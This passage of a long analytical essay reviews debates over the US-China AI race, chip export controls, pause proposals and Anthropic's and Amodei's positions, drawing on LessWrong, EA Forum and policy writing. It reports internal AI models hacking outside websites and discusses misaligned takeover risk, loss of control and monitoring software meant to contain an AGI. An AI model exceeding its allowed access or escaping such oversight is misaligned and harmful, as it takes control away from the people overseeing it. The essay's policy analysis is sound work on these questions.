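Scholars of international relations disagree about how much such stories matter. Many realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the balance of power, think China's rise made a technological conflict inevitable. Ducci and Lee argue that changing narratives shaped the American side of it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of academic and policy writing, gives governments and policy commentators much of the responsibility, because they had come to see AI's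 military and civilian uses as vital to national security. On that view, companies were often telling officials what they already believed.

A good defense of Amodei is that both the chip controls and the talk of an AI race began before his essay. A government commission called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and the Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, two years before the essay. According to a WIRED report that Liu cites, much of the work on those controls was done by a small group that included Chhabra, who did not yet work for Anthropic. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article from 2024, says that talk of an "AI arms race" had been growing for about five years. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds throughout them the belief that American AI companies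 advance the country's values and interests.

People who agree there is a race also draw opposite conclusions about policy. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, thought winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to encouraging China to make its own. Amodei thinks winning requires withholding those chips from China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both parties in Congress want to stop China from dominating AI. Republicans tend to conclude that regulation is dangerous, while Democrats argue that well-designed rules can help American companies.

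Amodei uses the race mainly to argue for chip controls, not against safety rules, but others can use the same premise to oppose those rules. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports on a summit where he said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country" and Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China had to come before regulating AI. A lawmaker who accepts that losing to China would be a catastrophe can easily conclude that anything that slows American companies is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has used this reasoning against regulation.

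Amodei's influence on policy is hard to measure. He forcefully opposed the H200 sales, and Trump allowed them anyway, which suggests that he had little influence over this administration on the issue he cared about most. In November 2026 the government acted against smuggling, rented chips and distillation, as Anthropic had asked in May. But the House had already voted in January to restrict rented chips, so that isn't clear evidence of his influence either.

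### Racing among people who worry about AI

The third claim may matter most to rationalists, because it concerns their own community. Alexander's article shows how respectable the goal of winning has become there. He assures readers who care about China that people worried about AI safety "actually want to win the race", because anyone who understands what superintelligence could do will be reluctant to let dictators have it. He cites a Washington Examiner article that credited effective altruists in Washington with some of the strongest bills to preserve the American lead.

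Amodei probably didn't cause this. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank where several people behind the 2022 controls had worked. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Liu discloses.) Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, four months before Amodei's essay. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States spend extra time on alignment, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Alexander doesn't appeal to Amodei's authority. He reaches the same conclusion from a belief in superintelligence and a dislike of dictators, which many people on LessWrong already had.

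Amodei may still have influenced where researchers chose to work. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund, but Amodei runs a leading lab that was hiring people who worried about AI, and he gave them a reason to think that building it quickly could be the responsible choice. But Alexander supports both strict export controls and safety regulation, and a researcher who agreed with him could want China to fall behind without wanting Anthropic to go any faster.

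## Do chip export controls buy time, and would the time go to safety?

Critics of the entente strategy object least to its export controls. Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander support them, as do many people on LessWrong and the EA Forum who don't want anyone to race. They usually argue that the controls lengthen the American lead, and that American developers could use the extra time to work more carefully. The evidence that controls lengthen the lead is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that developers would use the extra time for safety.

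The argument also assumes that an American lead is safer than a Chinese one. A LessWrong post, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, lists the usual reasons for thinking a Chinese lead would carry more existential risk ("x risk"). If alignment requires modest extra money and effort, American labs may be more likely to provide them. American safety advocates also have some influence over those labs and the US government, but hardly any in Beijing. According to the post, national loyalty may also partly explain the preference for an American lead.

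*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, from the EA Forum, adds a reason to prefer an American lead that doesn't depend on trusting the American government more than the Chinese one. Because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. A large American lead is at least possible, and only a large lead leaves room for slow, careful work.

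### Leverage or trust

After the Trump administration loosened the controls, EA Forum user ALESziegler argued, without much confidence, that this was good for humanity. If superintelligence might be close, the user wrote, the world needs an immediate international pause, and rivalry between the United States and China is probably the biggest obstacle to one. ALESziegler considered chip controls a hostile act in exactly the area where the two countries would have to trust each other. In the user's view, the controls make sense for someone who is very confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and much less confident about Chinese superintelligence, but that confidence is "wholly unfounded".

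ALESziegler made a separate argument in case superintelligence is a century away. The United States usually reserves restrictions this severe for pariah states such as Russia, and countries avoid military aggression partly to avoid such restrictions. If China faces some of them anyway, it has less reason to avoid aggression. ALESziegler called this argument perhaps too abstract, and it is the weaker of the two because China still has a great deal of trade with the United States to lose.

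Someone who works on export-control policy replied that a pause needs leverage, because China will agree to stop only if the alternative is "a race they're losing". The policy worker argued that giving China chips first would remove its reason to sign, and that countries disarm as part of a treaty rather than before it. The policy worker also thought the diplomatic damage was already done, since the controls dated from October 2022 and Beijing would not forget them if they were lifted.

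ALESziegler answered that leverage is useful only to a government that wants a deal. The Biden administration had no intention of agreeing to a pause when it imposed the controls, and the Trump administration had even less. In this view, the United States already has plenty of power over China but lacks trust, and lifting the controls would restore some of it. ALESziegler pointed out that Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

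Another participant thought a negotiated pause unlikely but still supported the controls, mostly because they would give the United States slack that it might use for safety. This person argued that individuals can't choose their government's strategy, so they should favor measures that help in the most likely cases. ALESziegler accepted that controls help a country that plans to secure a lead and use it, but feared that they would "poison the well" for later negotiations.

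ALESziegler preferred that the United States first propose a shared regulatory framework and explicitly tie the controls to China's refusal, much as it tied sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. The United States would try to win outright only if China still refused. This addresses a weakness in the case for using the controls as leverage, because a threat works best when the other side knows how to make it stop, and Washington has not told Beijing what it would have to do to get the chips. Amodei isn't offering a trade either. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away.

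### Would China accept second place?

In a later post ALESziegler argued, again tentatively, that China would never sign a deal that left it behind. Its leaders see the century before 1949 as one of humiliation by countries with better technology, and much of their program aims to keep that from happening again. China has also caught up in many industries. So ALESziegler expected either a continuing race or a deal that set the same ceiling for both countries, which would require the United States to wait for China to catch up or give up some of what it has. Successful controls would make such a deal harder, because the United States would have a bigger lead to give up.

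ALESziegler suggested that this might be why the nuclear powers limited their arsenals only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. The two sides did agree in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, when the United States was still far ahead, but that treaty didn't limit how many weapons either could have.

In a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the United States is mostly building AI while China is mostly learning to build chips. If a treaty stopped both from building AI, China could keep improving its chips and would be in a better position when the treaty ended. A fair treaty would therefore have to wait five to ten years, restrict Chinese chipmaking as well, or otherwise compensate the United States.

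One treaty can't easily satisfy both objections. Beijing would find it hard to accept a treaty that freezes the present gap, and Washington would find it hard to accept one that lets China close it. As part of a compromise, the United States could relax its chip controls in stages as China accepted inspections, but only if the American government were willing to do so.

### Alexander's arithmetic

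Safety rules also shorten a lead, and Alexander tried to estimate by how much. He started from a tenfold American advantage in total compute, which he thought was worth one to two years. He then looked at the main American safety bills of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

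Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run such tests on public models. Alexander guessed that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work itself. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of training. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the outside audits and location-reporting chips that he expects advocates to ask for next.

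If training costs 2 percent more, a tenfold advantage becomes a 9.8-fold one. To see what this means in time, suppose as Alexander does that each tenfold difference in compute is worth one to two years. The lead then shrinks with the logarithm of the advantage:

| Change | Compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
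| Safety rules double costs | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| The US sells China advanced chips | 1.7 times | 9 to 18 months |

The last row uses a projection that Alexander took from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington also approved the chip sales it was then considering, the ratio would fall to 1.7. These ratios are for new compute, so the US advantage in total compute would take some years to fall that far, but the sales would eventually reduce the US lead about 90 times as much as the safety rules would. Alexander complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, who say they want to beat China, support the sales.

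The result depends on a few assumptions, most importantly that safety rules add expense rather than delay. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Alexander's points but disputes this one. It argues that Facebook's legal department, with about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, slows the business by far more than its 2.5 percent share of staff. Alexander did ask about delay, and his 1 percent is supposed to include it. But a company can't make up for lost time with extra chips as easily as it can pay for extra tests. If a rule made developers wait a month before training each new model, the United States would lose about a month of its lead however many chips it had.

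Alexander's estimate of the lead may also be too long. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter cited Epoch AI's estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, while better methods make each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. At those rates, a country would take 17 to 20 months to make up a tenfold difference through added compute alone, which is within Alexander's range. With better methods as well, it would take only 10 or 11 months. That is fairly close to the six to nine months by which American models have been ahead, and a shorter lead makes each month of delay a larger share of it.

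The reply on Strange Loop Canon also warns that rules tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008, and that China could change its strategy quickly if it came to believe in superintelligence. If AI systems start to improve themselves while the two countries are close, every month might matter. These are good reasons to be less sure of Alexander's conclusion, but they don't reverse it for every rule. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, an EA Forum post, points out that the United States can require companies to report incidents, or clarify who is liable for harm, without slowing its AI progress. Some rules might even help the lead, since restricting who can see research or download a model's weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones.

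Alexander makes a good case that the United States can adopt the rules in those bills without losing its lead in AI. By his numbers, they would use less than 1 percent of it. But they would use so little because they would barely change how fast anyone builds AI. Someone who wants export controls so that developers can slow down at a dangerous moment needs rules, or promises, that would use much more of the lead.

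### The buffer in Amodei's essay

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Many LessWrong readers had the opposite reaction, and they argued most about a remedy near the end of the essay.

Amodei admits that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. He doesn't think democracies can stop or even substantially slow AI, because authoritarian countries would keep going. But he sees a path to "a slight moderation", in which democracies delay autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. The delay would give democracies a "buffer that they can 'spend' on building powerful AI more carefully", while still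 moving fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". He would address the race among companies within democracies through a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation.

This is the best answer Amodei has given to people who say he only wants to win. In an interview with Jordan Schneider a year earlier, he imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, but the 2026 essay gives no such figure. He writes that democracies "can" use the buffer this way, but never asks Anthropic or anyone else to promise to.

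Amodei writes that the buffer from export controls can last a few years at most, because China will eventually build its own chips. Alexander expects China to be able to compete seriously on compute by about 2035, and probably to pull well ahead after that because of its factories and energy supply. He adds that Nvidia makes a 90 percent profit on its advanced chips in the United States, whereas Beijing would make Huawei sell at close to cost, so equally good Chinese chips might cost a tenth as much. He says he has no great plan for this.

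The value of the controls depends on when powerful AI arrives. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of its arrival at 25 percent within three years of January 2026 and about 50 percent within eight. On those odds, there is nearly an even chance that the American advantage in chips will run out before powerful AI arrives. AI has advanced quickly since January, which makes an early arrival look more likely and the controls more useful. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* treats a later arrival as a reason to relax the controls, since they can also make American companies lose their position in world markets. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI in any case.

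### What Greenblatt and Mowshowitz objected to

Greenblatt agreed with Amodei that AI poses massive risks and that humanity may well mishandle them. He praised him for saying that governments in democracies need hard limits on their own use of AI, which he thought might cost Anthropic politically. His disagreements about China were mostly practical:

- **A deal:** Amodei sees no way to convince autocracies to stop. Greenblatt thinks the two countries could verify and enforce a joint slowdown, although he doesn't expect them to want one enough. He thinks a reasonable American government would pursue it strongly.
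- **Threats:** Amodei seems to want democracies to use overwhelming power to undermine authoritarian governments, without considering a deal that gives those governments a share. Greenblatt thinks this encourages them to race harder.
- **Theft:** The best-equipped spies could easily steal models from AI companies, which would leave China much less far behind than its chips suggest. The United States could steal Chinese models too, so it is unclear how much it needs to spend just to keep up.

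Under one very simple deal Greenblatt suggests, the United States and China would each destroy a large part of their compute, which would slow progress. Inspectors would find this easier to check than most limits on research. But if both countries destroyed the same share, the United States would still have several times as much compute as China, so ALESziegler would expect Beijing to refuse.

Greenblatt also described how a country could use a lead in compute to improve safety. It would match the compute its rival uses to make AI more capable and put the rest into safety, which would be 90 percent of its compute if it had a tenfold advantage. But the time to do this is when AI systems are doing most AI research themselves, and progress may then be so fast that cutting compute by a factor of five or ten gains little time. At the growth rates the LessWrong commenter cited, a cut of that size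 would gain about 7 to 11 months today, but only about a month if progress were ten times faster. Greenblatt concluded that an advantage in compute probably does allow a moderate slowdown, but that the picture is complicated.

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed completely with Amodei's argument against selling chips to China, writing, "It really is this simple." But he didn't think an "aggressively adversarial" way of describing the situation would lead to good outcomes. Amodei warned that countries might use AI to gain power over other countries, and Mowshowitz replied that the United States is presumably the most likely to try this.

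Mowshowitz titled his section on the buffer "Oh Well Back To Racing". In his view, the world is on a path likely to kill everyone, and the most responsible of the companies is offering a slight moderation. He noted that Amodei doesn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later, in case it becomes necessary. Mowshowitz suspected that Amodei felt he couldn't discuss this publicly, so he didn't take the omission as strong evidence of what Amodei thinks.

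Both men also objected to how Amodei treats people who are more worried than he is. Amodei warns against "doomerism", which he describes as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Greenblatt agreed that some people are sensational about the danger, but said this is no argument against the danger being very high. He puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at around 40 percent, and says some of Anthropic's alignment researchers also think the risk is much higher than Amodei does. He wanted Amodei to answer their arguments instead of simplified ones.

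Mowshowitz was angrier and called parts of the essay a clear strawman, especially the claim that pessimists assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference, because an AI with a hundred goals has as much use for power as one that wants paperclips. Mowshowitz still thought the essay was good in many respects and a mild reason to think better of Anthropic.

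A reader could accept all of this and still agree with Amodei about China. But tone does bear on strategy, because someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely will see less reason to use up a lead on preventing it. Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic, on how Anthropic's standard of proof seems to have changed. In 2023 the company wrote that it should act as if alignment might be very hard unless it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In the essay, Amodei makes much stronger action depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". A developer following the older rule would use its lead early, slowing down until it had good evidence of safety, while one following the newer rule would keep going until it had good evidence of danger and might never use the lead for safety at all.

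### Greenblatt's ranking of plans

In an earlier LessWrong article, Greenblatt sorted responses to AI risk by how much governments and companies are willing to do. Plan A is a strong international agreement to slow down. In Plan B, the United States secures a lead and uses it for safety. In Plans C and D, government helps little, and the result depends mainly on how the leading company behaves. ALESziegler thought C and D were closer to scenarios than plans, since nobody would choose them if A or B were available.

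Amodei's buffer is a version of Plan B. Greenblatt would rather have an agreement but still sees some value in a lead, and his estimates show why. If Anthropic were three months ahead, he thought the chance of an AI takeover would still be high, perhaps around 20 percent. If it were two or three years ahead and used that time well for safety, he thought the risk would be substantially lower, but he didn't expect it to get that long. He objected that Amodei gives the impression Anthropic "has this covered". A commenter disagreed, pointing out that the essay calls legislation the only solution, which doesn't suggest that one responsible company would be enough.

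Greenblatt published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who are listed in the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want to delay superintelligence to 2040, make AI labs more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, calls a verified deal between the United States and China the least bad plan he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks it would still leave room for enormous economic growth.

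Alexander contributed some of the writing to Plan A, and in *Introducing Plan A* he calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, the American government realizes that it has no control over the situation as long as the race continues. Alexander also wants strict export controls and has told readers that safety advocates want to win. These positions are compatible, because a person can want an agreement most and still want the United States to be ahead if there isn't one.

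Plan A can't simply be a longer version of the buffer. If Alexander is right that China will be able to compete on compute by about 2035, a delay to 2040 would outlast the American advantage by around five years. The United States could slow down for a few months, or perhaps a year or two, without China's cooperation, but for anything much longer it needs China to slow down as well.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

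Suppose the controls work, the United States is nine months ahead of China, and the three leading American companies are within two months of one another. If the first company pauses for three months to work on safety while the other two keep going, the United States is still at least seven months ahead, but the company that paused falls to third. It can pause for at most two months before an American rival catches up, even though the country's lead over China is nine months. If it pauses for longer, it may lose customers, investors and staff, and its rivals may not use the time for safety at all.

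Amodei sees this problem, which is why he wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. If every American developer had to slow down together, none would fall behind the others by being careful. But he doesn't expect to get this easily, because American policymakers have largely rejected both the export controls and the "judicious regulation" that Anthropic asked for. He blames the trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI, and calls this a trap. Controls without the legal framework would give American companies more time, but leave each with much the same reasons to hurry.

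The laws that have passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, don't change this much, because neither would make a company use part of its lead for safety. Anthropic supported both, and Mowshowitz thought them a fine place to start. But he asked where Anthropic would go from there, because it had been reluctant about even modest proposals and had used the argument for "surgical" rules against SB 1047 in 2024. A company can still use part of its lead for safety voluntarily, and Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

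A commitment to slow down would have to settle when, for how long, and who decides. One LessWrong commenter wanted Amodei to say under what circumstances he would stop or change strategy. Another thought the key question was how much the chance of solving alignment rises with each year of lead that a developer gives up. A short American lead is worth a lot if most of the benefit comes in the first few months, but if alignment needs ten years, no export control will provide that much time. Amodei doesn't estimate how the benefit grows with time, so his readers can't tell whether a slight moderation would be enough.

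His essay also gives a strong reason not to use the lead to slow down. It repeats his argument that AI which helps build better AI could widen a lead, and he wants to make sure that no authoritarian country "gets to this loop first". An American leader that believed this would see every month of caution as a month in which its advantage wasn't growing. It could decide that slowing down would be safer later, with a bigger lead, and then delay again for the same reason once it had one.

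With a bigger lead, a state might lose less by pausing, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is ahead is more willing to pause. But Greenblatt expects the danger to rise fastest during the loop, because humans would then have the most trouble understanding what the new systems were doing. A developer that waited until that point to use its lead for a pause would have the most to gain from continuing and the least time to reconsider.

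## Was slowing down unavailable?

Amodei wants democracies to use a lead for safety because he doesn't think anyone can stop the race. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he said he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing AI, largely because he thought it impossible. "We have geopolitical adversaries; they're not going to not make the technology," he said. He added that even slight proposals had met with "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

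Rival states might refuse to stop, but somebody could test that by asking them. Capital is mainly a domestic obstacle. Investors can make a slowdown politically difficult, but a frightened government can overrule them, so "impossible" is too strong a word for the obstacle investors pose.

A LessWrong user compared the interview with Anthropic's March 2023 statement of its views. In that statement, Anthropic considered a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is "essentially unsolvable" and developers "must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Its role would then be to collect evidence and warn the world's institutions so they could prevent dangerous AI. In a slightly better scenario, its role might involve halting AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like good ones until very powerful systems existed, which makes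 good behavior by today's models weak evidence against those scenarios. The user concluded that Amodei was not doing what Anthropic had said it should do.

Amodei's prediction that a pause won't happen doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's 2023 plan to call for one. But that plan depends on institutions being able to act on the warning. If Amodei is right that they can't, Anthropic has no useful plan for the scenario it considered most dangerous.

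### Tegmark's alternative

Tegmark thinks governments could hold AGI back without an agreement. In *The Hopium Wars*, he proposes that they regulate AI much as they regulate drugs and aircraft:

1. Each country sets safety standards for AI products. Dangerous products face strict rules and harmless ones face few or none, just as fentanyl needs more regulation than hammers.
2. Companies can sell any "tool AI", or AI that people can control, but they have to show with numbers that a product qualifies.
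3. Nobody knows how to control AGI, so companies can't release it until they find out. The standards also cover its development, as they do for research that could cause a pandemic.
4. The United States and China harmonize their standards and push other countries to adopt them, so that companies can't move somewhere with weaker rules.

He expects countries to start doing this out of self-interest, as they do when they regulate medicines. AI companies would also have a strong reason to work on control, because an AGI that passed could be very profitable. He thinks tool AI could meanwhile provide almost everything people are excited about, including new medicines and safer roads. If AGI takes another couple of decades, he thinks it will be worth the wait.

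Several commenters liked Tegmark's criticism of the entente better than his plan. One said that most people take "tool AI" to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include an agent that worked independently, as long as people could control it in some unspecified sense. The commenter thought the plan amounted to "build AI safely". Another said the definition assumed what needed to be shown, that people can control the AI. This is easy to show for AlphaFold, which works only in a very narrow domain, but much harder for an assistant that manages somebody's daily life.

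Tegmark replied that companies would have to prove their products safe, as drug companies do. This answers the charge of circularity well, because a rule can ban products that haven't been shown to be safe without assuming that any ever will be. But the requirement makes his plan more drastic than it sounds. A commenter asked in 2024 where OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, would fit. Nobody could give confident numerical guarantees about it, so a strict regulator might have had to ban it and perhaps the whole line of research.

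The problem is bigger now. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Those models would clearly fail Tegmark's test, and the companies would struggle to prove that their public models pass it. Tegmark describes his strategy as going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, but the strategy might have to start by taking the most popular AI products off the market.

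It is also unclear what the numbers would measure. Engineers can test how often a jet engine fails, but one commenter compared a reliability score for an AI to an honesty score for your uncle. Another was more hopeful, because software around a model can inspect every program the model runs and everything it saves to memory. That second commenter thought such inspection might contain an AGI, though probably not a superintelligence.

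Safe tools could also help people build unsafe ones. One commenter said that a harmless superassistant is "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

### Enforcing a ban

National standards wouldn't stop the secret military projects mentioned earlier. One commenter thought the United States and China would pause only if each could confirm that the other had paused, and that confirming this is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. The commenter suggested automated inspections that protect privacy, under which a country that monitored itself for a given risk could see the reports of every other country that did the same.

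Another commenter thought enforcement would get harder every year. Even if governments stopped all large training runs, researchers would keep finding more efficient methods and hardware would keep improving. The commenter expected that within ten years, AI capable of improving itself would come within reach of small private datacenters, then home servers, and finally ordinary computers. Governments would have to watch ever smaller machines, and eventually they might have to confiscate powerful personal computers, block encrypted traffic and inspect one another's secret military sites. The commenter didn't believe they would do this, however scared they were.

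The growth rates from Epoch AI mentioned earlier give a sense of how quickly this could happen. If better methods make each chip three times as effective every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need:

| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 3,700 |
| 5 | about 400 |
| 10 | fewer than 2 |

This probably exaggerates the problem, because researchers find some of those methods by running large experiments, which a ban would stop. But it shows that the objection depends on how long the ban lasts. Inspectors would still be looking for datacenters during a three-year ban, but they might have to look almost everywhere if it lasted the couple of decades that Tegmark is willing to wait.

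### What if China refuses?

Akash, who also wanted the United States to try cooperation first, asked Tegmark whether anything would make him support an entente. Akash described three possible worlds. In the current one, governments aren't worried enough and companies race to AGI. In a better one, governments worry and try to coordinate. In the worst, which Akash called "world #3", governments are worried, but there is strong evidence that at least one major power refuses to cooperate and is heading for AGI anyway.

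Akash saw only two choices in world #3. The United States could try to get to AGI first, which is essentially the entente, or it could give up and hope that its adversary changed course. Akash didn't think there was enough evidence that we live in that world, and warned that many people have strong incentives to claim we do.

Tegmark replied that each country would stop out of self-interest once its leaders understood the payoffs. He said they didn't yet understand because of a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he compared to the campaigns for tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline.

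Tegmark doesn't really answer Akash's question about what happens if China understands the danger and goes ahead anyway, because he only says that it wouldn't. Chinese leaders could understand the payoffs and still think the chance of losing control was only 20 percent. Amodei has a plan for that case, and Tegmark doesn't. But Akash's warning is just as important, because anyone who wants to race can justify it by saying that China has already refused.

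### When Anthropic said it would pause

Anthropic took a different position from the one in Amodei's interview when it published *When AI builds itself* on June 4, 2026. The company wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could work, and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause. It promised to help develop ways for companies to verify that others had stopped. If such methods existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

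Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking that they had stopped would be difficult, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many other uses. Whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The company pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can solve such problems, but noted that the inspections and trust behind arms control agreements took decades to build.

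So by June Anthropic was treating a pause as a hard engineering and diplomatic problem, which is more accurate than calling it impossible and gives people something to work on. It still opposed relying on one company to pause alone. Any lab could do so immediately, but Anthropic thought a solo pause would mainly change who was in front, and that a badly designed slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

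A LessWrong commenter asked, "Which less cautious actors, Anthropic?" Another suggested Elon Musk's xAI, which in their view didn't care about alignment, and China, which trains models to censor themselves. (Censorship is a poor measure of caution about losing control.) The first commenter replied that a company racing toward recursive self-improvement without having solved alignment is itself a bad actor, whatever the others do.

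Another commenter gave the best defense of Anthropic's position. The commenter argued that if doom is certain, the company should stop, since stopping can't make things worse. If the risk is somewhere in the middle, it should stay in the race as long as its extra care removes more risk than its presence adds by speeding everyone up. This is the "saviour premium" from Tan's model, minus the risk from the added speed.

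The defense leaves out the chance that Anthropic doesn't finish first. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 20 percent if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and 30 percent if a rival does, and Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first. Staying in the race then lowers the risk from 30 percent to about 27, but only if Anthropic's competition doesn't add risk by speeding up everyone else. If it adds more than about three points, racing makes a takeover more likely. Anthropic could also make its rivals safer by publishing its research or influencing regulation, but then its case for racing depends on that influence as well as on its own caution.

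A pause by Anthropic alone might do more than change which company leads. One LessWrong post argued that it could also alert governments, as the company's Mythos model had. A skeptic thought that China would mostly not believe the warning and that developing countries would just be confused. Anthropic would lose the money for its safety research, and its American rivals might not spend any more on theirs. The skeptic thought a pause could work if Anthropic first tried every fix it could find, then worked hard to explain that neither it nor anyone else could build AI safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to raise a very similar alarm.

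### Was it a promise?

Many news outlets reported that Anthropic had called for a pause. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai, said the same and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* disagreed, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using vague language to reassure people who worry about AI while telling investors that they would keep going. It quoted Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the paper. When a CNN interviewer asked him whether the company wanted the industry to slow down, Clark began by saying, "We're going to keep building it."

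A LessWrong commenter supplied the rest of Clark's answer, in which he said that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that at some point we might want the option to take our foot off the gas. ControlAI's quotation made him sound much more dismissive than he was. Others pointed out that wanting the option to pause later is a clear position, and a sensible one for somebody who expects AI to go well but isn't sure.

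ControlAI was right that Anthropic made no commitment. "We expect that we would" is a prediction, and the company gave no trigger or deadline. Its firmest promise was to organize discussions and publish the results. One commenter was heartened that Anthropic was more or less saying somebody should stop it if they could stop everyone else too. Another wanted it to bind itself in the meantime, for example by giving outsiders the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years.

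ControlAI also noted that two years earlier Amodei had called support for a pause the far end of an already extreme view, and said that his company's policy was the reverse. Anthropic now sounded more open to the idea, but ControlAI considered this a change in talking points and expected the company's actions to change little.

### The airplane model

A few hours after ControlAI's article appeared, Amodei published another essay. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear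 materials more than airplanes and need stricter measures.

This is close to Tegmark's 2024 proposal, which used the same agency as an example. The two proposals differ mainly in what happens before release. Tegmark would restrict the development of AGI and make the company prove that it was safe, while Amodei would let companies develop it and have the government step in if testers found a serious danger.

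Amodei hardly changed his position on foreign policy. He still wants the coalition of democracies from his 2024 essay, and compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He doesn't propose talks with China about slowing down, although his company had said a few days earlier that a real pause would need labs in several countries to take part.

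*The Three Filters*, which ControlAI's Alex Amadori had just published, argues that most strategies for superintelligence lead to war, extinction or permanent dictatorship. Amadori thought Amodei's essay failed on all three. In his view, a coalition trying to stay ahead would still have to cut corners, and a country about to lose would have reason to attack before the coalition's advantage became decisive. He wanted a worldwide restriction on developing powerful AI because he thought restricting its release wouldn't be enough. Nate Soares complained that Amodei's essay had only "one throwaway line" about loss of control.

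Soares was unfair, since loss of control is one of the four dangers that could get a model blocked. But Amadori's distinction between development and release is important, because a company can use a model for its own research long before selling it. The models that hacked outside websites in July were internal, so a regulator with power only over releases would have had no authority over them until the companies wanted to sell them. Amadori's worry about war is harder to assess, since it depends on whether Chinese leaders come to believe in superintelligence.

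### What happened when the two governments talked

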